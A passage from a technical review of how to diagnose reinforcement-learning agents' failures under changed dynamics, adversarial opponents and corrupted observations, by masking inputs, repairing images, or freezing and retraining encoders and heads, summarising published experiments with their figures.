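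For the agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and whose features contain only the location, going right at location 6 has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training uses Q as the weight, each of the many successes strongly reinforces going right, while the rare failure has a weight of 0 and so has no effect. If training uses the advantage instead, a success has a weight of 0.006 and a failure has a weight of −0.994, so one failure counts about as much as 166 successes.

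On average over unlimited data, training on advantages gives the same update as training on Q. The advantage helps because real training batches are small and often contain no failures. In all three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions, while agents trained on Q did poorly.

Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which enlarges the tiny weights of routine successes. Suau found that this rescaling removed the benefit in Key2Door, which may explain why PPO had failed in the earlier study. The test environments are toy ones chosen to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones.

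### Errors that grow while the features stay fixed

In the grid worlds, narrow data damaged the network. Broader data can also cause trouble if they don't match the policy being evaluated. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded experience. They trained an agent normally, froze its value network up to the last hidden layer, and used those features to estimate the value of the agent's own policy. The features contained the information needed for this estimate because they came from a network that had already learned these values.

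Wang and colleagues started with a million steps recorded from the agent itself, then added steps from a policy that acts at random, without removing any of the original data. The table shows the typical error of a standard linear method's estimates for two simulated robots. The true values averaged about 321 for the hopping robot and 337 for the walking one.

| Recorded data | Error, hopping robot | Error, walking robot |
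|---|---|---|
| Agent's own steps only | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| Plus 0.5 million random steps | 9.38 | 32.73 |
| Plus 1 million random steps | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| Plus 2 million random steps | 16.86 | 67.78 |

A small example shows how extra data can do this. Suppose each state has one feature, and the estimated value is θ times that feature. State A has feature 1 and leads to state B, which has feature 2 and ends the episode. The correct θ is 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. In each round of training, the learner calculates a target for every recorded step, equal to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and fits θ to those targets by least squares.

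If θ is too high by 0.01, the estimate for B is too high by 0.02, so the target for A is too high by 0.0198. The target for B is exact because nothing follows it. With one recorded step from each state, the new error in θ is

(1 × 0.0198 + 2 × 0) / (1² + 2²) ≈ 0.004,

so the error shrinks by 60% per round. With eight more recorded steps from A, it becomes

(9 × 0.0198) / (9 × 1² + 2²) ≈ 0.0137,

and the error now grows by 37% per round. The feature is the same in both cases and can represent the true values exactly. The extra data give too much weight to A, whose target repeats the learner's own mistake, and too little to B, whose target would correct it.

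Wang and colleagues found this kind of exponential growth in some of their experiments with real features. They also tested whether the estimates could distinguish the agent's policy from a worse one when the extra data came from the worse policy. In 19 of 24 comparisons across six tasks, the error was larger than the difference between the two policies' values. The tests favored the method, since Wang and colleagues chose its one setting by checking against the true values.

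The experiments test value estimation, not control, and an agent can act well on poor value estimates if they rank the actions correctly. Still, the results show that a new value function fitted to frozen features can estimate values poorly because of the mix of recorded data, not just because there is too little of it.

### Changed physics with the true state as input

A dynamics shift is easiest to study in agents that receive positions and velocities directly. If the encoder only passes these numbers on, any loss of return comes from the policy failing, from the new dynamics limiting the return any policy could achieve, or from both.

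The physical state usually doesn't include the quantities that changed, such as mass or friction. An agent without memory therefore has to respond to the same position and velocity in the same way whether a cart is light or heavy. Even the best single policy may then get a lower return than a policy trained for one particular mass.

Chen and colleagues varied mass and friction together in a version of CartPole and measured how far an agent's score dropped. For each size of change, they looked for the combination in which the agent scored worst. A standard PPO agent averaged 498 points both in normal conditions and in the worst case with changes of 32%. Its worst-case average fell to 252, about half, with changes of 64%, and to 223 with changes of 80%.

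Most of that loss was avoidable. The best agent in the study averaged at least 418 points in every combination with changes of 64%. In the conditions where PPO fell to 252, a better policy could have recovered at least 165 of the 246 lost points. The best agent trained only under normal physics, so training in the changed conditions might have recovered more.

Recent methods for learning from recorded data are also vulnerable to changed dynamics. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a simulated hopping robot on data from that robot and from a version with a smaller range of joint movement. At test time, they altered how the joints moved. The policy lost 40.9% of its score under a medium change and 72.4% under a hard one. When they kept only a tenth of the data from the original robot, the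 losses were larger at every level. They think the policy overfitted to the dynamics in its limited data. Some of the loss may be a task limit, since a robot with altered joints might not be able to hop as well however much it trained.

These scores do not show whether the agents failed because familiar actions had new effects or because the changed physics took them to unfamiliar states. To help separate these causes, an experimenter could record the states that an agent visits under the changed physics, restore the original physics, and start the agent from those states. If it performs well from them, unfamiliar states are probably not the main problem.

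### Training over varied dynamics

The oldest common remedy is domain randomization, which Chen and colleagues trace to work on simulated robots by Tobin and colleagues in 2017 and Peng and colleagues in 2018. The agent learns how the same action turns out under different masses or levels of friction, so it can choose actions that work across the range. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy may still fail outside the chosen range, and that real robots encounter disturbances nobody thought to include.

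How the physics varies during training also matters. Changing the pole length within episodes gave Mráz and Biedenkapp a 13% gain over agents that had also trained on varied lengths.

Random opening moves gave Witty and colleagues' agents practice in more states, but always under the same rules. An agent with some memory could adjust its actions to the current physics. Chen and colleagues gave their walking robot's network the last five observations, from which it could in principle detect that the robot was carrying extra weight.

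### Smoothness penalties on the critic

Chen and colleagues tried to make agents robust by using the search for nearby low-value states described earlier, without varying the physics. The critic supplies the value estimates, and sharp, spurious dips in them would make the search's results far too low. If the estimate changes by 50 points per unit in each of CartPole's four numbers, a search of ±0.01 lowers it by about 2 points. If the critic wrongly puts that change at 1,000 points per unit, the same search lowers the estimate by 40, and the agent learns to avoid a harmless state.

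To prevent this, they add a penalty to the critic's training loss:

λ·(|∂V/∂s₁| + |∂V/∂s₂| + …)².

The terms inside the brackets are the slopes of the estimated value V with respect to each number in the state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can help only through the actions that the policy learns from the critic.

The table shows the worst-case CartPole scores. Chen and colleagues tried five search sizes from 0.001 to 0.01, and the last two columns show averages over all five.

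| Change in mass or friction | Standard PPO | Search of 0.003 with penalty | Search with penalty, average | Search without penalty, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 498.5 | 498.1 | 495.8 | 489.0 |
| 32% | 498.4 | 497.9 | 489.2 | 471.0 |
| 48% | 470.0 | 494.1 | 449.9 | 418.8 |
| 64% | 252.3 | 390.3 | 320.2 | 317.4 |
| 80% | 223.3 | 357.1 | 255.8 | 265.9 |

Chen and colleagues highlight that, with a search size of 0.003, the full method scores 60% more than PPO under the largest changes. The averages are much less impressive. For changes of 64% or more, the search helps but the penalty adds almost nothing, and for changes of 48%, the average is below standard PPO. With a search size of 0.005, the full method scored only 142.8 under the largest changes. An engineer who can't test under the changed physics wouldn't know which size to choose. Each result also averages only four training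 runs.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty mainly helped the agent learn the task. With a search size of 0.007, the agent scored 469 points in normal conditions without the penalty and 6,942 with it. With a search size of 0.003, the full method beat PPO under every change in physics. But it lost slightly more under the largest changes, falling from 6,985 to 4,223 while PPO fell from 6,340 to 4,005. Its higher scores under changed physics therefore reflect better overall performance rather than a smaller loss.

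Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated Unitree Go2 walking robot. The penalty reduced the critic's estimated sensitivity to its input by 58% to 97% and the policy's by 7% to 28%, but smoother policies were not reliably more robust. At one penalty strength, the robot received more reward than PPO in a bounding gait under normal physics (14.2 against 11.3) but far less under the largest changes in weight and friction (3.1 against 9.0).

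They then tested the real robot with a load of two or four kilograms, using a policy trained with a weaker penalty. The robot's movements changed less abruptly than under PPO in all six tests, but it followed the commanded speed more closely in only three.

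## Tests that hide or replace what the agent sees

An opponent in a game can make an agent fail physically, by pushing or blocking it, or just by being visible. To find out which happened, an experimenter can leave the opponent in the game and change only the agent's input. If the failure disappears, it depended on what the agent observed, and if it stays the same, the cause is more likely to be physical.

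The experimenter can either hide part of the observation by setting it to a fixed value or replace a corrupted observation with a repaired or true one. The network's weights stay the same in both cases.

### Hiding an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues hid an opponent from a simulated humanoid robot. In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. The runner receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the blocker's joints. An earlier project had trained the runner for at least 680 million steps against past versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

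The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

To hide the blocker, the researchers replaced its joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blocker stayed on the field and could still get in the way.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins, runner sees it | Blocker's wins, position hidden |
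|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the normal blocker made the runner lose more often, so the fixed input is not an advantage in itself. Hiding the adversarial blocker almost eliminated its wins, so it had been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than by obstructing the runner. The task limit is also close to zero, because an agent that ignored this blocker could win 99% of the games.

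The runs with a normal blocker also help to avoid a false negative. Suppose another blocker wins 75% of games by both obstructing and misleading the runner. Hiding its position stops it from misleading the runner but also stops the runner from dodging it, so it might still win 75%. An experimenter who looked only at those two win rates would wrongly conclude that the runner's observation of the blocker played no part.

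The disturbance isn't exactly the same in both conditions, because the adversary observes the runner and reacts to it. The adversary was also trained only against a runner that could see it. One trained against the masked runner might win far more than 1% of games, presumably by physical means.

### Unfamiliar opponents and misleading ones

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won just because it looked unfamiliar, using two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that never activated its joints. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. Both presumably collapse too, so seeing an opponent on the ground isn't enough to make the runner lose, and the adversary must have found particular positions that do. The result is less clear in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, where these opponents won 30% to 50% of games. Some of those wins may just be missed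 shots.

In a sumo game, where falling loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack was much less effective in a version with four-legged robots, where the adversary controls 15 numbers in the victim's input instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are more vulnerable when an adversary controls more of their input. However, a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

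They then recorded both 64-unit hidden layers of the victims' networks over 20,000 steps of play against each opponent, and fitted a probability model to the activity recorded against a normal opponent. Activity against the adversary was the least likely under this model.

This doesn't explain why the runner loses, because the random opponent produced activity that was almost as unlikely and hardly ever won. In sumo between humanoids, even two normal opponents produced activity as unlikely as the random one did. A falling runner also receives unusual readings from its own joints, so the fall may cause some of the strange activity. Analysing only the steps before the runner loses its balance would help. Because the model treats both layers as one list of 128 numbers, it can't show where in the network the problem starts.

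### When the adversary changes its method

Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. (Their figures for the original runner vary by a point.) A runner trained further against only the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of that ability, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training.

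The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Hiding the adversary from the runner wouldn't stop the runner from tripping over it, so the masking test should give the opposite result here. The same game and the same way of training an adversary can produce either kind of failure, so the experimenter has to repeat the masking test for each new adversary.

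### What masking leaves open

Masking shows that the failure depends on the observation, but it doesn't show which part of the network mishandles it. The runner's unmasked observations were accurate. The mask replaced the blocker's true position with a false but familiar one, so it didn't supply correct features in the sense that the definition of representation failure requires.

At least two explanations fit the results. The early layers might turn the adversary's strange pose into features that normally accompany a charge from the left, and the head would make the runner dodge an attack that isn't coming. Or the features might correctly describe a body lying on the ground, but the head never learned to run past one. The mask removes the strange pose from the input, so it would prevent both failures. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner may rely on features that are useful against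 normal opponents but easy to manipulate, like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Testing that would require intervening inside the network, for example by swapping its parts.

### An adversary that can only stand in view

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) designed a simple simulation in which a human cannot physically interfere with a robot. The robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while the human moves about on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human can affect the robot only through what the robot observes. The human's position is irrelevant to the task, so an ideal robot would ignore it.

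The robot receives the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and the exact number of boxes each agent is holding. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, so the maximum is 6. Each step subtracts 0.005 points, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps.

Lim and Soh used PPO to train five robots alongside a human who took random steps. All five scored close to the maximum with that human. For each robot, they then trained three adversarial humans to reduce its return, and mean returns fell by up to 126%. The drop can exceed 100% because the step penalty can make the return negative, and a robot that does nothing for a whole episode scores −2.5. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner and the robot froze on its way to the second box, which leaves a score of about 0.5. The worst pairing averaged about −1.5, so in most of its runs the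 robot can't have delivered even one box.

Some adversaries also harmed robots they never trained against. One adversary that trained against the fourth robot reduced the third robot's return by 6.05 points, and hurt the second robot more than the adversaries that trained against the second robot did. All the robots trained with the same kind of human, so they may share gaps in their experience.

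The random steps had kept the human in a fairly small area. Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots with a human who covered more of the space by walking 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning. The new robots' mean returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 with all 15 adversaries, so the effect had essentially disappeared. It is unclear whether these adversaries had trained against the new robots or the old ones. If they trained against the old ones, new adversaries might still succeed, as they did in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues.

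### Exact inputs still pass through hidden layers

These robots had no camera, so faulty image perception can't explain their failures. The failures could still come from faulty learned features, because each robot's network has two hidden layers of 64 units between the exact input and the action.

Suppose the robot needs its distance d from a box, and one unit in the first layer computes d + 0.5h, where h is the human's position. A second unit equals h but can't rise above 1. The next layer subtracts half of the second unit from the first, which gives d as long as h is at most 1. If the human never goes past 1 during training, the result is always right, so training doesn't correct the dependence on h. When an adversary stands at h = 3, the first unit gives d + 1.5 while the second stays at 1, so the result is d + 1. The robot acts as if the box were farther away than it is.

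Whether this is a representation failure or a policy failure again depends on where the encoder ends. If the encoder includes the first layer, the loss is a representation failure, because setting the second unit to its correct value of 3 would let the next layer recover d. If the encoder ends at the raw input, the same loss is a policy failure.

Lim and Soh considered whether a robust robot would set the weights on the human's position to zero. The weights were well above zero in both the original robots and the new ones that the adversaries couldn't disrupt. Later layers can cancel an irrelevant input, so its first-layer weights don't show whether it affects the action. Lim and Soh suspect that the new robots learned to respond correctly to a wider range of human positions, but they haven't tested this.

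### Replacing the camera with the true state

The converse test starts with a wrong observation and corrects it. If the perturbation affects only the observation, a perfect correction from the first step restores the agent's ordinary conditions, so the experiment is unnecessary. The test is more informative when the perturbation also changes the physics, or when the correction has to be computed from the corrupted observation alone.

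Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example of the true-state comparison in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to control simulated robots from exact positions and velocities. They then permanently froze each network, which they call the expert, and trained a second network to estimate the object's state from camera images. The boundary between encoder and head is unusually clear because the estimator produces physical quantities in known units and the expert turns them into actions.

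One version of the estimator was trained only to predict the state accurately. Another was trained with increasing emphasis on making the expert choose the same action from the estimated state as it would from the true state. The table shows how often the robots succeeded.

| Task | Expert with true state | Accurate-state estimator | Action-matching estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
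| Move a ball to a target | 96.2% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| Roll two balls to targets on an open tray | 84.6% | 28.9% | 64.1% |
| Turn a cube in the hand | 82.6% | 79.2% | 77.2% |

On the open tray, replacing the first estimator's output with the true state raises success by 55.7 percentage points, so that much of the shortfall is due to the representation. The expert still fails 15.4% of the time with the true state, and those failures are due to the policy or the task.

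The same frozen expert does much better with the second estimator because some estimation errors change its actions more than others. For example, an error of 1 in a ball's position might change the action by 10, while an equal error in its speed changes it by only 0.1. Two estimators with the same average error could perform very differently. Greater accuracy may also explain some of the improvement. In the single-ball task, an estimator trained the second way had a typical error of 0.70 cm in the ball's position relative to its target, compared with 1.37 cm for one trained the first way.

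The study also shows why the policy has to stay the same. Policies trained to imitate the expert directly from images succeeded in less than 1% of attempts to turn the cube in the hand. A policy trained to imitate the expert from the true state succeeded in only 0.4%, while the original expert reached 82.6% with the same information. The failure therefore came from learning by imitation rather than from vision.

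On a real robot arm, the cube-pushing system reached 19 of 25 targets (76%), compared with 99.2% in simulation. Shcherba and colleagues mainly blame differences in physics, because the real cube turned too far or not far enough. They could have checked this by giving the expert the cube's true position. They already tracked that position using markers on the cube, but used it only to detect when an episode should end. If success had stayed near 76% with the tracked position, the camera estimates would not have been the main problem.

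### Repairing corrupted observations

Outside a simulator, the true state is rarely available, so researchers usually try to repair the observation instead. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) did this to defend policies that were already trained. Its method detects an attack and removes it from the observation, and performed about as well as leading forms of adversarial training.

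Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested repair on eight simulated control tasks. They corrupted the images with rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or compression, and switched between these every five steps on average. The physics and rewards stayed the same. A separate network repaired each image before it reached DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. The share of lost return that the repair recovers is

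(repaired − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

| Task | Clean | Corrupted | Repaired | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 749 | 13 | 699 | 93% |
| Finger turn | 929 | 558 | 878 | 86% |
| Walker walk | 974 | 915 | 946 | 53% |
| Finger spin | 543 | 483 | 489 | 10% |
| Average of all eight | 769 | 562 | 730 | 81% |

The overall figure of 81% depends heavily on the cheetah task, which accounts for 736 of the 1,656 points lost across the eight tasks. The average of the eight separate percentages is about 65%.

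The repair network receives only the corrupted image, one frame at a time, so whatever it recovers must come from information still in the image and what the network had learned about these scenes. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable even with corrupted images. The experiment doesn't show whether DreamerV3's encoder or its head contributed more to the loss, because the repair happens before both.

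A failed repair is harder to interpret. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), a repair model cleaned up numerical state readings before a shared policy used them. A simple version of this setup performed poorly because the repair model relied on knowing the true state at the start, so the result is not evidence against the policy.

### Checking that the policy stayed the same

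Fang and colleagues used one DreamerV3 agent per task and kept its weights fixed across the clean, corrupted and repaired runs. Each agent had trained on images from which another network had removed the background. The repair network removes the background too, so the repair also puts images into the format the agent was trained on.

The clean run used images without a background, while the corrupted run had no preprocessing. If the corrupted images kept their backgrounds, some of the 207 lost points may be due to the unfamiliar background rather than the rain or blur. Running the same agent on clean images with the background left in would separate the two effects.

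The format matters. Fang and colleagues tried four general-purpose image repair networks, which return full images. The best of them scored 546.6 on a slightly different set of eight tasks, while the group's own network scored 759.9. The general-purpose networks may have repaired the images quite well but still left the agent with a background it had never learned to handle.

Their experiment on a real robot arm is a better test of an unchanged policy. They fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model that chooses movements from camera images and a written instruction, on full images from 193 human demonstrations. They then ran the same policy with and without repair. The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster.

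| Condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

This is strong evidence that the policy could still do the tasks if it received usable images. But the policy learned from demonstrations, so the result may not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

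Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, also did not change the model's weights. They put distracting objects in a toy kitchen and edited them out of the robot's images, which raised success by 20% to 40%. Their method first blurs each irrelevant object and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. It removes only objects whose blurring changes the plan by more than 2 mm, because editing can leave flaws in the image. In one example, the robot succeeded after the method removed three objects, but failed when it also removed a knife and a cup that had little effect on the plan.

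### Gains that come from something else

Repairing an observation may also help when nothing is wrong with it, for example by smoothing the image. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) controls for this in a test of repair with a fixed vision-language-action model. Each of its 300 cases has an undisturbed run and a second run that repeats its actions until sensor noise begins. The study subtracts the improvement in undisturbed runs from the improvement in noisy ones. If repair raised success from 40% to 60% with noise and from 80% to 85% without it, the study would count only 15 of the 20 points.

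An episode may succeed after a repair by chance, particularly if the experimenter repairs only episodes that failed. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied corrections to the movements of a frozen π0.5 model. On the task where correction helped, 63.5% of failed episodes succeeded after a correction, but 43.2% succeeded when rerun without one. About two thirds of the apparent rescues could therefore have happened without any correction. Tests of observation repair also need to rerun failed episodes without the repair.

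The robot-arm results of Fang and colleagues are unlikely to be due to chance, since the unrepaired policy succeeded in only 3 of 80 trials with blur or dim light. But their six-point gain in finger spin could easily be due to chance, because the repaired scores had a standard deviation of 102.

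## Tests that freeze, swap or retrain one part of the network

To find out whether the encoder or the head mishandles an observation, an experimenter has to treat the two differently. The experimenter can train them on different data, retrain one of them after the failure, or join one agent's encoder to another agent's head.

### Colours that are new to the head or to the encoder

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained encoders and heads on different sets of images. Their robot is a single finger with three joints that moves a cube around a bowl-shaped arena. They first trained 240 encoders, without rewards or actions, on simulated images with cubes of eight colours. Each encoder learned to compress an image into ten numbers from which a second network could redraw it.

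They then froze the encoders and trained heads by reinforcement learning, using only four of the eight colours. Each head had two hidden layers of 256 units and received the ten features together with the exact angles and velocities of the joints. One task was to reach the cube with the finger, and the other was to push the cube to a target. They trained 4,800 heads for reaching and 960 for pushing, then repeated the training with a penalty on the weights in the head's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies.

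The first test used the other four colours, which the encoder had been trained on but the head had not. The second used colours new to both. Agents that earned more reward in training also tended to earn more in the first test, but training reward did not predict reward in the second. This makes sense because nearly all the reaching policies had almost perfect training scores, and those scores depend only on how the encoder handles colours it was trained on.

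A measurement that takes much less computation predicted both results. Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to predict the cube's position and the other physical quantities from the frozen features, using images with some colours, and then measured the error on images with different colours. Encoders with a low error on the held-out colours led to higher rewards in the first test. In the second, low error on colours the encoders had never seen was linked even more strongly to higher rewards. This link came mainly from the cube's position and rotation, which the head could learn only from the image. Teaching the finger to reach takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training these predictors, so an engineer could use them to choose an encoder before training any policy.

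The head also mattered. Penalizing the weights in its first layer improved results in both tests, even though the encoders were the same. The penalty may have made the head rely less on features that carry colour. So a better head can prevent some of the drop in performance even when the colours are new to the encoder.

The first test doesn't isolate the head either. An encoder trained on blue cubes can still mix colour into the features that encode position. A head trained without blue cubes would then get the cube's position wrong.

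Träuble and colleagues also replaced the cube with a sphere in the reaching task. With the training colours, the average success score was 95%. With colours new to the encoder, almost 70% of policies still brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average.

These results are correlations across many agents. They can help an engineer choose between two encoders, but they don't show how many points a particular agent lost because of its encoder. Measuring that loss would require giving the same head correct features or retraining it on the new colours. Apart from the sphere, the simulated tests changed only the object's appearance, so they didn't test how heads handle heavier cubes or weaker motors.

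The real-robot test has the opposite problem because it changed the images and the physics together. The researchers ran 960 reaching policies on the real finger without further training, and many did well. Policies that had coped with new colours in simulation tended to do better, as did those whose encoders allowed accurate predictions from real images. The researchers then tested 50 policies with such encoders on green and blue cubes, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. The correlations suggest that the change in images caused some of the failures, but any given policy might have failed because the real joints respond differently. For pushing, where physics matters more, the paper presents three successful episodes as examples.

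### Retraining one part at a time

A more direct test starts with an agent that fails in a changed environment. In that environment, the experimenter freezes the encoder and retrains the head, then restores the original agent, freezes the head and retrains the encoder.

| Retraining only the head | Retraining only the encoder | First interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the score | Does not | The features are adequate and the old head is at fault |
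| Does not | Restores the score | The old head is adequate and the features are at fault |
| Restores the score | Restores the score | The two parts no longer match, and either can adapt |
| Does not | Does not | Both parts must change, the task limit is low, or the training failed |

All four interpretations can be wrong. For example, a retrained encoder can compensate for a bad head. Suppose a head that balances a pole on a cart applies 2 units of force per degree of lean, and a heavier cart needs 3. The encoder can learn to output 6 degrees when the pole leans 4, so the old head applies the required 12 units. The score recovers even though the original encoder was accurate and the fault was in the head. An experimenter can catch this by checking whether the retrained features still give the true angle.

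A large head can also hide a poor encoder. Suppose one feature equals the pole's angle under one background and minus the angle under another, and a second feature is +1 or −1 depending on the background. A linear head can't recover the angle from these features, but a head with hidden layers can learn to multiply them. In the extreme case, the encoder just copies the image and the head learns all the visual processing. The retrained head should therefore be the same size as the original, and it helps to repeat the test with a smaller one. Another useful control is to train a new head on a frozen, untrained encoder of the same design. If that head does equally well, the recovery is little evidence of what the original encoder learned.

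Retraining can also teach a new skill. If a driving agent trained on straight roads fails on a winding one, a retrained head may recover the score by learning to take bends. Under the definitions used here, the recovered points count as policy failure, even though the old head had no defect that mattered on straight roads. Testing the retrained agent on straight roads would show whether it lost its old skill while learning the new one. The experimenter should also give a copy of the original agent the same amount of extra training in the original environment, since extra training alone might have improved the agent.

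When the dynamics change, *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) retrains the part of the network that predicts the next state and leaves the encoder unchanged. This assumes that the old features contain everything the new dynamics require, and retraining only the prediction head is a way to test that assumption.

Experimenters can also vary how many layers they freeze. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) studies this in encoders transferred to new tasks. It compares, layer by layer, how well features from frozen and retrained encoders predict action values. The two predicted about equally well in the early layers, but the frozen encoder stopped improving after the third convolutional layer in a jumping game and after the second in a set of simulated control tasks. Retraining too many layers reduced the reward earned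 during training. An encoder that needs to change may therefore need to change only in its last layer or two.

Even if retraining the encoder succeeds, the benefit may be limited to images like those used in the retraining. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains robots in simulation with a frozen encoder pretrained on natural images, partly to keep its features from specializing to the look of simulated images.

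### Failed retraining with the skill intact

If the environment changes only in appearance, the old head should still work, and retraining the encoder should be enough. *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations* (van Driessel and Francois-Lavet, 2021) found that retraining only the encoder often fails.

Their first environment was a maze of 8 by 8 tiles, each with a numerical value, and the encoder summarized the agent's situation in two numbers. After training, they multiplied every tile value by −1 and retrained the encoder with the rest of the network frozen. An exact solution exists, because reversing the sign of every weight on the input would restore the original features. Yet retraining failed in 19 of 22 attempts from one trained agent, compared with one of 22 from another.

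The failed encoders mostly settled on a mirror image of the old features. For example, if an encoder multiplies a tile value by −1, a value of 0.5 used to give the feature −0.5 and now gives 0.5, so retraining starts from the mirrored layout. This layout keeps neighbouring positions close together, so the frozen part that predicts the next position makes only small errors. To reach the correct features, the encoder would have to move every position through zero, where different positions would coincide, and one of the training terms penalizes this overlap.

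The researchers repeated the experiment in larger mazes where the agent collects keys. They trained six agents and retrained each one's encoder six times. Two agents recovered every time and two never did. The failed agents' training errors looked small, but their score was −5, which is what an agent gets for 50 steps without finding a key. Retraining the whole network worked best, and even training from scratch did better than retraining only the encoder. So when encoder-only retraining fails, the head may still be good.

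An experimenter who can show the same states in both versions can avoid the search. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (2018) used pairs of ordinary and negative images and trained the encoder to give each negative image the features of its original. Because the old features are the training targets, a mirrored layout would produce a large error.

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, describe a case where retraining failed even though the agent still had the skill. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Breakout, then changed the picture by adding shapes that had no effect on the game, and the agent's score collapsed. They tried several combinations of frozen, retrained and randomly reset layers for 60 million frames each, and the best took as long as training from scratch.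 With a rectangle added, training from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while networks that started from the trained agent struggled to pass 200.

They then left the agent unchanged and trained a separate network to translate the altered images back into ordinary ones. The original agent scored 302 in the ordinary game.

| Addition to the picture | Score without translation | Score with translation |
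|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

The figures are a little inflated, because they come from a test game and the researchers used game scores to choose the best translator. But the agent couldn't have gone from 3 points to 300 unless it already knew how to play. An experimenter who had only tried retraining could easily have concluded that the policy was useless in the altered game.

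The results in Road Fighter, a driving game, are harder to interpret. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on each of the next three. Translation raised those scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050, and further training brought all three above 10,000. Policy failure doesn't explain all of the shortfall that remained after translation, because the translator sometimes left out other cars, which the agent then hit, or painted bonus cars red, which the agent then avoided. The agent probably also lost some points because it hadn't learned to handle bends, which the later levels have and the first level lacks.

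### Learning from another agent's data

Retraining on recorded data is safer and takes fewer resources than retraining on new attempts in the environment, but it can make a good encoder look bad. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in pairs to study this. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its experience. A passive agent with the same design but different initial weights learns from the same data in the same order, and never chooses the actions in the training games.

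The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of states, averaged over 57 games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the passive agent misjudging actions that the active agent rarely takes. Suppose going left is worth 50 and going right 48, but the passive agent values going right at 51. If it learned from its own play, it would go right and discover the mistake. Instead, it learns from the data of an agent that nearly always goes left, which contain little to correct the error.

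In a harsher version, the researchers copied a well-trained agent, froze the original, and continued training the copy on data the original generated. The copy started with good features and a good head, but its score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

They also ran pairs in which the passive agent used the active agent's first layers and trained only the rest of its five-layer network on the shared data. The more layers the two agents shared, the better the passive agent did. When it trained only the final linear layer, it matched the active agent.

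This shows that the data were good enough to train an output layer on features that the active agent had learned. The ordinary passive agent may have had bad features, but sharing layers also leaves the passive agent fewer weights with which to generalize wrongly from common actions to rare ones. Ostrovski and colleagues favour the second explanation. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could freeze the passive agent's own lower layers and let it retrain the output layer by playing. If it then did well, its features had been good enough.

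A large head can therefore make the encoder harder to judge, because it can hide a poor encoder if it learns by playing and fail on a good one if it learns only from recordings. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

### Joining one agent's encoder to another's head

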